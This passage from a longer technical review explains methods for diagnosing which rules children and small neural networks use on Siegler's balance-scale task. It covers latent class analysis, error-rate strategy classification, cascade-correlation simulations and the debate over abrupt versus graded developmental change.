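P(c | r) = P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₙ | c) ÷ P(r)

Suppose two classes of children are equal in size. Members of the Rule II class get each conflict-weight item right with probability 0.9, and members of the Rule III class with probability 1/3. A child who gets all four conflict-weight items right has a 98% probability of belonging to the Rule II class. If the child gets only two right, the probability is 14%.

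Suppose the Rule II class is nine times as large as the Rule III class. For the child with two right and two wrong, the probability of Rule II rises from 14% to 60%, and the diagnosis changes even though the answers are the same. A latent class diagnosis therefore depends partly on who else took the test. The same would be true of a network assessed alongside other seeds or checkpoints.

#### What the classes looked like

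Jansen and van der Maas (1997) applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found groups that followed rules, but some of the rules differed from Siegler's, and no group had acquired the correct rule. They also had trouble identifying the rules of pupils who seemed to be in transition, and their models did not fit answers from McClelland's network.

Six of the nine classes that Hofman and colleagues found were easy to interpret. Four matched Rule I, Rule II, addition and torque. The other two were not on Siegler's list. One group thought the side with the smaller distance would go down, and the other gave distance priority over weight. The remaining three classes gave mixed answers that Hofman and colleagues could describe only loosely. A latent class is only a group of people with similar answer probabilities, and the equation does not require those answers to come from a rule.

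They also reported the average probability that children belonged to the class the model assigned them. It was 0.95 for Rule I, 0.75 for torque, and only 0.65 for Rule II and for addition. A child labelled Rule II therefore had, on average, about a one in three chance of belonging to another class, which a fixed cut-off would have hidden.

The number of classes also depends on how the researcher sets up the model. An earlier analysis of the distance items alone found four classes, while Hofman and colleagues found three using the same answers. They attribute the difference to their version of the equation, which does not allow a probability of exactly zero.

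The method assumes that each person stays in one class throughout the test. Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task*, studied 905 people aged 5 to 19 and found that some used rules consistently and others did not. Jansen and colleagues report that children following Rule I tended to give the same pattern of answers on different parts of the test, while some children following Rule II switched to Rule III.

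Latent class analysis needs many test-takers, and Hofman and colleagues warn that estimates for classes of about 20 people are imprecise. An investigator could get enough data by training hundreds of small networks from different seeds, but a single large model has to be diagnosed from its own answers.

### Adding an error rate

Psychologists who study decisions often need to diagnose which strategy an individual uses. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) developed a method for this, and *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (Hilbig and Moshagen, 2014) describes and extends it. Each candidate strategy predicts an answer for every item type, and a person using that strategy gives the predicted answer except when they make an error, which happens with probability e. For each strategy, the investigator finds the value of e that best fits the person's answers. The investigator then picks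 the strategy with the lowest BIC from the candidates, which include guessing.

The error rate e must be the same for every item type on which the strategy makes a definite prediction. Without this requirement, the method would only measure how often the person agreed with each strategy, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, give the example of the recognition heuristic. Someone using it to choose the larger of two cities picks the one they have heard of. People's choices often match this rule more than 80% of the time, but they mostly match it when it gives the right answer and depart from it when it gives the wrong one, so the mismatches are not random slips.

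The same difficulty arises with the balance scale. Across all possible problems, a person who adds looks like someone who follows the torque rule but makes errors 8% of the time. But all the apparent errors fall on the 52 problems where the two rules disagree.

Hilbig and Moshagen illustrate the requirement with a person who faces three types of choice, 100 times each, and picks option A 80, 70 and 60 times. One strategy, which chooses by the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options, predicts A every time. Its best-fitting error rate is 30%, so it should produce about 70 choices of A for each type.

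To check whether 80, 70 and 60 are close enough to what the strategy predicts, the investigator can calculate G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E), where O is the observed number of choices in each category and E is the predicted number. Here G² is 9.66. If the strategy were correct, G² would exceed 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time, so the investigator should reject the strategy, even though it correctly predicts 70% of the choices.

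### A worked example with ten items

The scale with five pegs and up to five weights has exactly ten problems on which the torque rule predicts "left", the addition rule predicts "balance" and the weight-counting rule predicts "right". In one of them, the left side has 2 weights on peg 3 and the right side has 4 on peg 1. Suppose a network answers "left" to six of the ten, "balance" to three and "right" to one. A proper test would also include the mirror images, but these ten are enough to show the arithmetic.

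If a follower of any rule makes errors on 10% of items, split evenly between the two other answers, then each predicted answer has probability 0.9 and each of the others has probability 0.05. The torque rule predicts six of the ten answers, so the probability of the whole set under that rule is 0.9⁶ × 0.05⁴, or about 0.0000033. The addition rule predicts three, which gives 0.9³ × 0.05⁷. The ratio is 18³, so the answers are 5,832 times as likely under torque as under addition.

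If torque, addition and counting weights are the only candidates and were equally likely beforehand, the probability of torque is now 99.98%. But a network that guesses at random among the three possible answers would produce this set with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 0.0000169, which is about 5 times the probability under torque. Including guessing as a fourth equally likely candidate lowers the probability of torque to 16%.

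The result also depends on the error rate. The network departed from the torque rule on four items out of ten, so the best-fitting rate for torque is 40%. Each predicted answer then has probability 0.6 and each of the others 0.2. The table shows how likely the ten answers are under each candidate, compared with guessing:

| Candidate | 10% error rate | 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | 0.20 | 4.4 |
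| Addition | 0.00003 | 0.16 |
| Counting weights | 0.0000001 | 0.02 |
| Guessing | 1 | 1 |

With a 40% error rate, the answers are about 4.4 times as likely under torque as under guessing. This comparison is biased towards torque, because the error rate was chosen to fit the answers, while guessing has no adjustable rate. Averaging over all error rates from 0 to 67%, the rate at which torque would do no better than chance, reduces the ratio to 2.3. The BIC, where lower is better, also corrects for the fitted error rate. Torque's better fit lowers its score by 2.97 points, but the penalty for fitting the rate adds 2.30, which leaves torque ahead by less than a point.

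Ten items are too few to distinguish guessing from using the torque rule with many errors. The usual procedure would probably not identify a rule here anyway. Hilbig and Moshagen report that researchers normally reject any strategy with an error rate above 30% or 40%, but they admit that the exact limit is a matter of taste, so this procedure brings back an arbitrary cut-off.

### When the right rule is not on the list

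Comparing candidate rules always produces a best fit, even when none of them fits the answers well. Adding guessing as a candidate helps identify test-takers who follow no rule, but not those who follow a rule the investigator hasn't considered.

Moshagen and Hilbig simulated people choosing between two options based on four cues. The candidate strategies were to follow the most reliable cue, to choose the option that more cues favour, or to add up the cues weighted by reliability. When the simulated people followed one of these strategies with 10% random errors, the method identified it at least 97.9% of the time.

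They then simulated 1,000 people who followed a strategy that was not on the list: go through the cues in order and pick the first option that three of them support. The method should have left all of these people unclassified, but it gave 85% of them a label, split about equally between the most reliable cue and the weighted sum. The evidence also looked strong, with the best-fitting candidate beating the runner-up by more than 3 to 1 in more than 99% of cases.

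The remedy is to test each candidate's absolute fit before comparing it with the others. Moshagen and Hilbig used the G² test described above and discarded any strategy whose predictions differed too much from the answers. This left 95.5% of the 1,000 people unclassified. The test also failed to diagnose a small share of the people who did follow a listed strategy, between 5.7% and 10.3%.

Hilbig and Moshagen later added a "none of these" candidate, which allows a different error rate for each item type. It can fit any set of answers, so it would always be chosen without a strong penalty for flexibility. They therefore replaced the BIC, whose penalty counts only the estimated quantities, with a measure that also counts how many answer patterns a model could fit.

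A test of the extra candidate used 1,000 simulated people who followed another unlisted strategy. Without the extra candidate, the method assigned 93% of them to the strategy of choosing the option that more cues favour, and the rest to guessing. With it, the method classified 99.9% as "none of these", and it still identified people who followed a listed strategy 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% without it.

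An absolute test can also change the diagnosis in the balance-scale example. Suppose a larger scale provides 40 items of the same kind, and the network answers in the same proportions: 24 "left", 12 "balance" and 4 "right". These answers are now about 380 times as likely under torque with a 40% error rate as under guessing. But if the errors were random, the 16 wrong answers should include about 8 "balance" and 8 "right". G² for this comparison is 4.19, just above the 5% limit of 3.84. Too many of the errors match the addition rule, so "torque with random slips" is probably the wrong description, even though it is the best on the list.

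Error rates also need careful interpretation in networks, because a network with fixed connection strengths and no randomness in its output always gives the same answer to the same item, whereas a child may slip on an item and get it right the next time. If the torque rule has a 40% "error rate" for such a network, the network departs from the rule on the same 40% of items every time. Repeating the items will not average these errors away, so the investigator should look at what those items have in common.

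A diagnosis of "none of these" can also mean that a candidate rule is missing. Hilbig and Moshagen gave 79 people a similar task, and the original method left more than a third of them unclassified. Most of the unclassified people fitted a version of the weighted sum in which errors become rarer as the evidence for one option grows. After Hilbig and Moshagen added this candidate and adopted the new method, only three people remained unclassified.

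## What did rule assessment find in small networks trained on the balance scale?

Psychologists began training neural networks on the balance scale in the 1980s to find out whether gradual learning could produce the stages Siegler had found in children. The networks passed through his rules in roughly the same order as children when scored by his method. Researchers then argued for about twenty years over whether that scoring was right, and especially whether any network had learned the torque rule.

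### McClelland's network

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes a network that James McClelland first published in 1989. The network has 20 input units, ten for weight and ten for distance. Each side of the beam has a separate unit for each number of weights and for each peg, so every problem switches on four units. The input doesn't encode order, so the network has to learn that three weights are more than two and fewer than four.

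The inputs feed four hidden units, two of which receive only weight information and two only distance information. All four feed two output units, one for each side of the beam, with values between 0 and 1. If the outputs differ by more than 0.333, the network's answer is that the side with the higher output goes down. Any smaller difference counts as "balance".

McClelland trained the network on two lists of the 625 possible problems. Problems with equal distances appeared five times each in one list and ten times each in the other, while all other problems appeared once. Equal-distance problems therefore made up 56% of the first list and 71% of the second. He ran the simulation twice with each list. In each epoch, or round of training, the program drew 100 problems from the list, adjusted the connections, and then gave the network a 24-item test adapted from one of Siegler's.

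For about the first ten epochs, both outputs stayed close to 0.5 on every item, which the scoring counts as "balance". A network that has learned nothing thus gets the four balance items and the four conflict-balance items right, or eight of the 24. After a brief transition, the networks settled into Rule I. A short, unstable period of Rule II followed, and then the answers to conflict items became variable. The networks generally stayed like this until the end, sometimes meeting the criteria for Rule IV. Excluding the initial period, 85% of the tests fitted one of the four rules, compared with about 90% of the children in Siegler's study.

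In the training lists, weight differed between the two sides more often than distance did, so the network learned to use weight sooner and followed Rule I first. In one run, the distance connections began to organise between epochs 20 and 40, but the answers still fitted Rule I because the effect on the outputs was too small to cross the 0.333 threshold. Once it crossed the threshold, the network moved through Rule II to Rule III within several epochs. The test therefore recorded a quick change of rule some time after the connections had started to change gradually.

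The match with Rule III was only approximate. Networks classified as using Rule III were right more often on conflict-weight items than on conflict-distance items, and McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that the networks did too well on conflict-balance items. Children also favored weight, but less strongly. A network with fixed connection strengths does not guess, so its answers to conflict items must have come from some consistent way of combining weight and distance.

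McClelland and Jenkins call two of their assumptions crucial: the extra equal-distance problems and the separate channels for weight and distance. Thomas, Richardson and colleagues tested the second in *Modelling individual variability in cognitive development* by training a similar network in which every hidden unit received both cues. Over ten runs, it learned 98% of the training problems but showed no strong sign of Rule I or Rule II early on.

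Thomas and colleagues also tried adding a third output unit for "balance", which changed the sequence of rules the networks followed. Networks with one or two layers of hidden units now started in Rule I and never got beyond Rule II. Only networks with three layers reached Rule IV. With two outputs, the answer is "balance" whenever neither side wins, whereas with three outputs the network has to learn when the beam will balance.

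### Networks that add units as they learn

Shultz and colleagues wanted a network that would reach Rule IV and stay there. In their own experiments, McClelland's network had reached Rule IV only by losing Rules I and II, so they turned to a learning program called cascade-correlation. It starts with no hidden units and alternates between two phases. In the output phase, it adjusts the connections to the output units until the error stops falling. In the input phase, it trains a pool of candidate hidden units to track the remaining error as closely as possible, then adds the best candidate to the network, freezes that unit's incoming connections, and returns to the output phase. The design has no separate channels for weight and distance.

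The training set also grew, starting with 100 problems and gaining one in each epoch of the output phase. In pilot runs without this expansion, the networks mastered their training problems before they had got very far through the rules. They were still following an early rule even though their training scores could not have improved much.

The main simulation consisted of 16 runs, each with its own random selection of training and test problems, and each lasting 300 epochs. The runs produced these sequences of diagnoses:

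| Sequence of rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| I, II, III, IV | 11 |
| I, II, III | 2 |
| I, II, IV | 1 |
| I, II, IV, then back to III and II | 1 |
| I, II | 1 |

Many networks went back and forth between two neighbouring rules before settling on the higher one. The 16 networks added 24 hidden units in total, and 13 of these additions coincided with a quick move to the next rule. Seven of those moves were to Rule III, five were to Rule IV and one was to Rule II. Every network reached Rule II, so most of them did so by adjusting existing connections.

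#### What the training bias contributed

In pilot runs without the 90% bias towards equal distances, the networks skipped Rules I and II and went straight to Rules III and IV. With the bias, most training problems had equal distances, so only the number of weights could decide which side went down. Those problems trained the network to use weight but did little to train it to use distance.

Nothing else in the design favours weight. The network receives weight and distance in the same form, and the correct rule multiplies them, so swapping their names throughout would leave the learning problem unchanged. A 90% bias towards equal weights should therefore produce networks that start by comparing distances and ignoring weight. The early part of the sequence comes from the choice of training data, and it explains children's development only to the extent that children's experience has a similar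 bias.

Shultz and colleagues also got the same order of rules without the bias, by training networks on weight items alone and then on all six item types. The sequence seems to require an early emphasis on weight, which could come from the environment or from something the learner already knows. Matching the order of children's diagnoses cannot show which source explains the order in children.

#### The diagnosis of Rule IV

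Thirteen of the 16 networks were diagnosed as following Rule IV at some point, but a system that adds weight and distance would usually get the same diagnosis. Shultz and colleagues examined the addition rule to see whether a simple rule could explain why children find problems easier when the torque difference is large, but they did not test whether their own networks were adding.

The networks may have been adding weight and distance instead of computing torque. The 52 problems that separate addition from torque made up about 1% of the problems drawn under the 90% bias, so adding would give the right answer about 99% of the time in training. It would be right on 95% and 97% of the problems in McClelland's two lists. Addition is also easy for a cascade-correlation network, which can follow the rule perfectly with no hidden units because each output unit already computes a weighted sum of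 its inputs. If the four connections to an output are equally strong, positive for one side of the beam and negative for the other, the output depends only on the difference between the two sides' sums of weight and distance.

### Do the answers fit rules at all?

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas found that their latent class models fitted pupils' answers but not those of McClelland's network. They concluded that rules could not describe the network's behaviour.

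This is compatible with 85% of tests fitting one of Siegler's rules, because the two methods treat departures from a rule differently. His cut-offs allow a few departures whether or not they form a pattern, whereas a latent class model assumes that departures within a class are unrelated to one another. Suppose a test has four distance items, with distance differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. As a network's distance connections grow, it might first get the item with a difference of 4 right, then the item with a difference of 3, and so on. A model with one class for Rule I and another for Rule II would treat a single correct answer as a slip that could happen on any of the four items, but in this network it would always happen on the item with a difference of 4. The model would therefore fit badly unless it had an extra class for each step.

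The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that McClelland's network moved between a few fixed rules and made random slips, but McClelland and Jenkins had not proposed that. They wrote that the network did not consult rules, although its answers could be scored as if it did. Schapiro and McClelland later objected to latent class analysis because it assumes that the answers come from a limited number of separate classes. They also reanalysed some of the data that Jansen and van der Maas had collected from children, and showed that the results could change depending on the restrictions the researcher placed on the model.

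Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2007 that networks had failed to show proper rule-like behaviour on the balance scale, despite several claims that they had. In the same article, they doubted whether Rule III was a proper rule in children, who seem to alternate between it and other ways of answering. Children and networks differ most clearly on Rule I, which children follow consistently across different parts of a test, and much less clearly on conflict items.

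### The exchange of 2007

Quinlan and colleagues extended this criticism to cascade-correlation networks. They repeated the earlier simulations, added to them, and applied latent class analysis to the networks' answers. The networks acquired some of the rules that people follow, along with the unfamiliar rules mentioned earlier. The evidence also strongly suggested that the networks could not master torque.

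Shultz and Takane replied mainly to the claim about unfamiliar rules. They argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, and they recommended disregarding such classes. They gave examples from networks, artificial data and psychological studies. In response, van der Maas and colleagues ran new simulations in which the analysis detected small classes reliably.

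These findings are compatible, because a method can detect every small class that exists and still report some that don't. Even when a small class is real, it may be hard to tell what its members are doing. Suppose 20 networks out of 500 form a class, and each has a 50% chance of getting a certain item right. The observed percentage correct could easily fall anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the investigator could not tell whether these networks were guessing among three answers or usually getting the item right.

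Discarding every small class would be a mistake in a study of networks, because it could remove the best evidence that some networks do something children don't. A researcher can train another 500 networks from new seeds to see whether the class reappears, a check that is much harder to do with children. Even a class that reappears may not represent a separate rule, since a gradual change like the one in the distance example could produce several small classes.

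Van der Maas and colleagues also rejected the suggestion that Siegler's scoring has advantages over latent class analysis, because Siegler's method is similar to a very restricted form of that analysis. The scoring yields no strange small classes because it cannot detect them.

They also pointed out that networks have trouble with balance items. These items are obvious to a child because both sides look the same, but in a network the effects of the left and right inputs have to cancel almost exactly at every combination of weight and distance. McClelland and Jenkins had already reported tests in which their network favoured one side and so missed balance items, which they said was not typical of children. The cut-offs can hide this weakness completely, because a network that gets all four balance items wrong and everything else right scores 20 out of 24, which is enough for a diagnosis of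 Rule IV.

Shultz and Takane added that the focus on diagnosing rules led researchers to neglect findings that rules do not explain. One example is the effect of torque difference, which Shultz and colleagues had found in their networks before they knew of the experiment with children. Van der Maas and colleagues disputed how much this effect counts against rules.

None of this answered the criticism that the networks had failed to learn torque, because the unreliability of small classes doesn't affect whether a network can solve problems that require multiplication. Shultz and Takane only conjectured that simple extensions of the network should be able to learn the torque rule.

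### Supplying the torque rule

Dandurand and Shultz built such an extension in 2009 and tested it on items where the candidate rules disagree. They reasoned that people rarely discover the torque rule from examples. In their experience, the few university students who used it without prompting said they had learned it in science classes. Dandurand and Shultz therefore gave their networks a ready-made torque function to imitate this teaching.

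The simulations used 20 systems, each made up of three networks and a program that chose between the answers of two of them. The intuitive network learned from examples, much as in 1994 and with the same 90% bias. The torque network could recruit the torque function just as it recruited ordinary hidden units. The confidence network learned to predict how accurate the intuitive network would be on each problem. The program used the intuitive network's answer if confidence was at least 0.95, and the torque network's answer otherwise.

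The function that the torque network could recruit was

TR = 1 / (1 + e^(−4D)) − 0.5

where D is the torque on the right side minus the torque on the left. If the beam balances, D is 0 and so is TR. If the right side has a torque just 1 greater than the left, TR is 0.48, and if the left side leads by 1, TR is −0.48. The targets for the network's "right" output were 0, 0.5 and −0.5, so the function came very close to supplying the finished answer. The network still had to select the function from a pool of candidates and learn how to connect it.

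Each system took a 24-item test like the one from 1994 and the two tests described earlier, one of addition problems and one of torque problems, which adding does not solve. The intuitive networks did well on the 24-item test and the addition problems but badly on the torque problems. The full systems did well on all three tests and got more than 90% of the 27 torque problems right without having trained on them.

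The intuitive networks' poor performance on the torque problems supports Quinlan and colleagues. These networks learned from the same kind of biased examples as the 1994 networks, and they did not learn torque. It is less certain that they were adding. The critical dimension rule, which follows whichever cue differs more, would get 86% of the 148 addition problems and 38% of the 52 torque problems right, so good results on the first set and bad results on the second fit that rule roughly as well as they fit addition. Counting the networks' wrong "balance" answers would help to decide between the two rules, since addition predicts this error on 40 of the 52 torque problems and the critical dimension rule predicts it on none.

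The success of the full systems is harder to interpret. Unlike the intuitive network, the torque network had the torque function and also trained on the other 25 torque problems. No network trained on the extra problems without the function, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The confidence network also had help, because besides the weights and distances it was given the size of the torque difference, which someone had to calculate by multiplying.

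Dandurand and Shultz describe earlier work in which cascade-correlation networks learned torque from examples alone, given long training and enough torque problems. But those networks did not go through the first three rules as children do. The early rules appeared when most training problems had equal distances, which made torque problems very rare, and the torque rule required many more of them. Supplying the torque function, together with 25 torque problems late in training, avoided this conflict.

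Quinlan and colleagues were therefore right that networks cannot learn torque from the biased examples alone, but some other networks can learn it. The exchange also showed that a Rule IV label means little unless we know which test produced it. In 1994, a network could be labeled Rule IV even if it was adding weight and distance, or if it got every balance item wrong. In 2009, Dandurand and Shultz accepted that a network had learned a torque rule only if it also solved new problems on which addition fails.

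Even similar tests gave different results. Shultz and colleagues found in pilot runs that most of their networks were well into Rule IV by epoch 300. The intuitive networks of 2009 had almost the same design and were tested with the same cut-offs, but they were still at Rule III on average between epochs 200 and 350. The later study used a newer version of the learning program and slightly different torque differences in its test, and the two studies may have counted epochs differently.

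A system that passes the stricter test may still not use torque on every problem. The full systems of 2009 took their answers from the intuitive network on 60% of the items in the 24-item test, 47% of the addition problems and 9% of the torque problems. Their answers could still be labelled Rule IV, even though they came from two procedures.

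## How can a mixture of rules be told from one graded rule?

A child who gets two of the four distance items right on Siegler's test fits neither Rule I, which gets them all wrong, nor Rule II, which gets them all right. Answers like these have three common explanations. The child may mix rules, following Rule I on some items and Rule II on others. The child may follow one graded rule, under which a larger difference in distance is more likely to change the answer. Or the child may follow a single rule but often make mistakes in applying it.

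In Siegler's 1996 "overlapping waves" model, children answer inconsistently because they know several strategies at once and switch between them. The chance of choosing each strategy changes gradually with age, but the strategies themselves stay distinct.

The psychologists Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson argued instead that children combine weight and distance in a single judgement. In 1982 and 1991 they reported results from versions of the task that allowed graded answers, and a weighted combination of the two cues described the children better than Siegler's rules did. Schapiro and McClelland take a similar view in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*. They describe a child who answers "balance" when the distances differ by one or two pegs but picks the side with more distance when the difference is larger. They think this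 child is moderately sensitive to distance rather than switching between rules. Anyone who thinks the child is switching has to explain why a larger difference makes the child use the other rule.

### Averages that fit the wrong rule

A rule can fit average data very well even if people seldom use it. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) gives an example from Siegler's research on addition. For about 15 years, researchers had accepted that children in the first two years of school add by counting up from the larger number, so for 3 + 6 a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". Solution times should then rise linearly with the smaller number, and average times in Europe and North America did.

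In a 1987 study, Siegler timed children in the usual way but also asked them how they had solved each problem. The average times again fitted the straight line, but the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies, and most children used at least three. The counting-up model accounted for 86% of the variation in times on trials where children said they had used that strategy, but never as much as 40% on trials where they reported another.

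The way children chose their strategies probably helped the average times fit the rule of counting up from the larger number. Children tended to recall the answer when both numbers were small, which is quick, and to count from one when both were large, which is slow. Average times would therefore rise as the smaller number increased, even across trials where no child used that rule.

Averaging can mislead in the same way when an investigator pools the answers of several networks. Suppose five networks each answer four distance items, with differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One network gets none right, one gets only the largest difference right, one gets the largest two, one the largest three, and one all four. The average accuracy on the four items is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which looks like a smoothly rising probability, although each network changes abruptly from wrong to right at some point.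 If the investigator pools a network that follows Rule I with one that follows Rule II, the average is 50% on every item, which looks like switching even though neither network switches. Each seed and checkpoint therefore needs its own analysis before any averaging.

### Three ways to be half right

The table shows three systems that each get half of their distance items right. One chooses between Rules I and II at random for every item, and another uses a graded rule. The third follows Rule II but makes errors on half of the items, split evenly between the two wrong answers.

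| System | Difference of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 50% right | 50% | 50% | 50% | All "balance" |
| Graded rule | 20% right | 40% | 60% | 80% | Mostly "balance" |
| Rule II with slips | 50% right | 50% | 50% | 50% | Half "balance", half the wrong side |

Accuracy at each distance difference distinguishes the graded rule from the other two systems. The type of wrong answer then distinguishes switching from slips, because neither Rule I nor Rule II ever picks the side with less distance.

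Telling a mixture from a graded rule takes more items than the usual test contains. Suppose a system answers ten items at each of the four differences and gets 2, 4, 6 and 8 right. These answers are about 71 times as likely under the graded probabilities in the table as under a constant 50%. With only one item at each difference, the evidence would typically favour the graded rule by about 1.5 to 1.

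The distribution of total scores is much less useful. A system that switches rules between items gets one, two or three items right on about 88% of four-item tests, and the graded system does so on about 92%. Total scores do reveal a system that chooses one rule for the whole test, since it gets either none or all four items right.

But some kinds of switching also produce a rising accuracy curve. If a system chooses Rule II for 20% of the items with a difference of 1 and 80% of those with a difference of 4, its accuracy is the same as the graded system's, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas built a computer model in 2003 that switches in this way. The model uses distance only if the difference is noticeable enough to make it retrieve distance from memory as something to compare, which is more likely when the difference is larger. On any one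 item, it either uses distance fully or ignores it.

### The torque-difference effect

Ferretti and Butterfield reported in 1986 that children do better when the two torques are further apart. This torque-difference effect became one of the main arguments for graded rules. According to Shultz and colleagues, Siegler's rules cannot explain it, because a rule that compares two numbers gives the same answer however far apart the numbers are. Their own networks showed the effect both midway through training and at the end.

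The addition rule weakens this argument because it fails only on conflict items with small torque differences. Finding the effect on conflict items therefore does not show that the rule is graded.

Distance items provide a better test because addition solves all of them. The torque difference on a distance item is the number of weights on each side times the distance difference, so an investigator can vary the torque difference while holding the distance difference constant. Jansen and van der Maas did this in 2001 with six items that all had a distance difference of 2. Three items had one weight on each side, for a torque difference of 2, and three had five, for a torque difference of 10. The children's scores on the two sets did not differ significantly. Torque difference seems to have mattered little on these items, but most children got nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, which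 left little room for an effect.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Jansen and van der Maas reanalysed the 1986 data and found it only at extreme torque differences. Schapiro and McClelland saw accuracy rising across all levels in the original results.

### Signs of a sudden change

If children replace Rule I with Rule II, the change should be abrupt, whereas a child with a graded rule could gradually become sensitive to distance. *Stagewise cognitive development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) proposed criteria for distinguishing these two cases. The criteria come from catastrophe theory, which describes mathematically how a small, continuous change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect.

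Jansen and van der Maas applied the criteria to 314 children aged 6 to 10 in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001). Part of the test was a series of nine distance items in which the distance difference rose from 1 to 5 and then fell back to 1. They looked for several signs of an abrupt change:

- **Bimodality:** scores cluster around two values, one for each rule.
- **An inaccessible region:** few or no children score between those two values.
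- **A sudden jump:** as the difference rises, a child changes from wrong answers to right ones and then stays right to the end of the series.
- **Hysteresis:** a child changes to right answers as the difference rises and back to wrong ones as it falls, but the change back comes at a smaller difference.

Jansen and colleagues give 000111100 as an example of hysteresis, where 1 is a right answer. The child first answers correctly at a difference of 4 as the difference increases, and is still correct at 3 as it decreases. Under a purely graded rule, with no influence from earlier items, the child should switch between wrong and right answers at the same difference in both directions. Researchers call that a Maxwell pattern.

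Jansen and van der Maas found all four signs and concluded that the change from Rule I to Rule II is abrupt. They did not find a fifth sign, divergence, in which scores would be more clearly bimodal on the items with five weights than on the items with one.

#### How strong the evidence is

Scores on the first part of the test were clearly bimodal. Five items counted towards the score. A child following Rule I should get one right, and a child following Rule II should get four right. Among the 298 children with complete answers, 52% scored 1, 24% scored 4, and 13% scored 2 or 3.

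Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, found a similar split in the answers of 779 people to four distance items. Of these people, 202 got none right, 30 got one, 31 got two, 67 got three and 449 got all four. A model with two groups, one getting 95% of items right and the other 5%, fit better (BIC 1,822) than a model in which accuracy rose smoothly with age (BIC 2,647). This is good evidence against a smooth effect of age but weaker evidence against graded rules, because a person with very high or very low sensitivity to distance will also get nearly everything right or wrong. The two groups also do not explain all of the scores. If everyone belonged to one of them and slipped at random, only about 11 people should have got exactly two items right, but 31 did.

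Schapiro and McClelland counted the patterns directly and found hysteresis in only 7 children (2.2%), a sudden jump in 26 (8.3%) and a Maxwell pattern in 11 (3.5%). About 64% of the children gave the same kind of answer throughout the series, as Rule I or Rule II predicts.

Thirteen of the 26 sudden jumps are weak evidence, because those children got only the first item wrong, and a child following Rule II who slipped on that item would give the same pattern. In a control series, Jansen and van der Maas kept the distance difference at 3 and changed only the greyness of the weights. Nine children still showed a sudden jump, though none showed hysteresis. Seeing one distance item after another may therefore have been enough to make some of them notice distance.

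Counting the opposite of hysteresis would also help. In this pattern, a child changes back to wrong answers at a larger difference than the one that first brought a right answer. Random variation should produce both patterns about equally often, but a tendency to stick with the current rule should not. Schapiro and McClelland's breakdown does not list the opposite pattern separately.

A longer series gives a much stronger test. Visser and Speekenbrink analysed 439 trials in which one person judged whether strings of letters were words, while the reward shifted back and forth between speed and accuracy. Their model had two hidden states, fast guessing and careful answering. On a scale where 1 means that only accuracy was rewarded, they estimated that a switch to careful answering became more likely than not at 0.46, and a switch back to guessing at 0.21. A model with the same switching point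 in both directions fitted significantly worse.

### A graded network with the same signs

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar also looked for these signs in McClelland's network. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996), they repeated his simulations and found no evidence of stage transitions. They concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce what similar tests had found in children.

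The network could not have shown hysteresis, because its connections do not change during a test and it has no memory of earlier items. It gives the same answer to a distance difference of 2 whether the difference is increasing or decreasing from item to item. A program that explicitly consulted Rule I or Rule II would also show no hysteresis if it treated each item separately. A hysteresis test therefore detects whether earlier items influence later ones, and the lack of hysteresis here is not evidence for or against the network using rules.

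Schapiro and McClelland confirmed that the original network had bimodal scores but no hysteresis or sudden jumps. They then added a little random noise to the input of each hidden unit during testing and let the network's attention to weight and distance vary from item to item.

In this model, attention to a cue is a number *g* that multiplies the input to the hidden units for that cue, giving an activation of 1 / (1 + e^(−*g* × input)). Each of the two cues has its own *g*, which starts each test at 1. After each item, the program interprets the network's two outputs as a definite answer. For example, it treats outputs of 0.83 and 0.21 as "left side down", which corresponds to 1 and 0. Without using the correct answer, it then adjusts attention to both cues so that the outputs would have been closer to those values. If distance contributed to a clear answer, attention to distance therefore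 tends to be higher on the next item.

They trained 30 of these networks and tested each one after 56 different epochs. The table compares them with the children and the original network:

| Pattern in the series | Children (314) | Original network (560 tests) | With noise and attention (1,680 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Maxwell pattern | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

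The new networks' scores were also bimodal, with few in between. A graded rule can therefore produce all four signs if one answer affects the next. Van Rijn and colleagues' switching model can also produce sudden jumps, hysteresis and Maxwell patterns, because retrieving distance once makes it easier to retrieve again. These patterns alone cannot distinguish switching from a graded rule.

Schapiro and McClelland chose their additions with the children's results in mind, which makes the close match less impressive. They had also tried letting the networks' connections change during the test. This produced hysteresis and sudden jumps, but made the networks worse on a second set of items at the end, whereas the children had improved.

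Some children changed more abruptly than the networks did. Between the first and last sets of items, 6.7% of the children went straight from the score Rule I predicts to the score Rule II predicts. Only 0.4% of the network tests showed this change, and adding more noise did not make it more common. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have used explicit rules but argue that most changes were gradual. Of the children who started with a score of 1 and improved, 57% reached only 2 or 3.

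### Rules on paper and graded answers online

Hofman and colleagues compared the two accounts using items of the same type. If a group of children all follow one rule, they should do equally well on every item of a given type, apart from random differences between items. If they follow a graded rule, items with a larger torque difference should be easier. The rule model allowed only differences between types, while a hybrid model also let torque difference affect answers within each group of children.

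The rule model was better on the paper test, which 779 children took. Another 808 children played Math Garden, an online game that gave them 20 seconds per item, told them whether they were right, and rewarded fast correct answers. For the 566 players who had answered all the selected items, the hybrid model was better, with a BIC of 9,461 against 9,510. None of the hybrid model's four groups matched Rule I, Rule II or torque.

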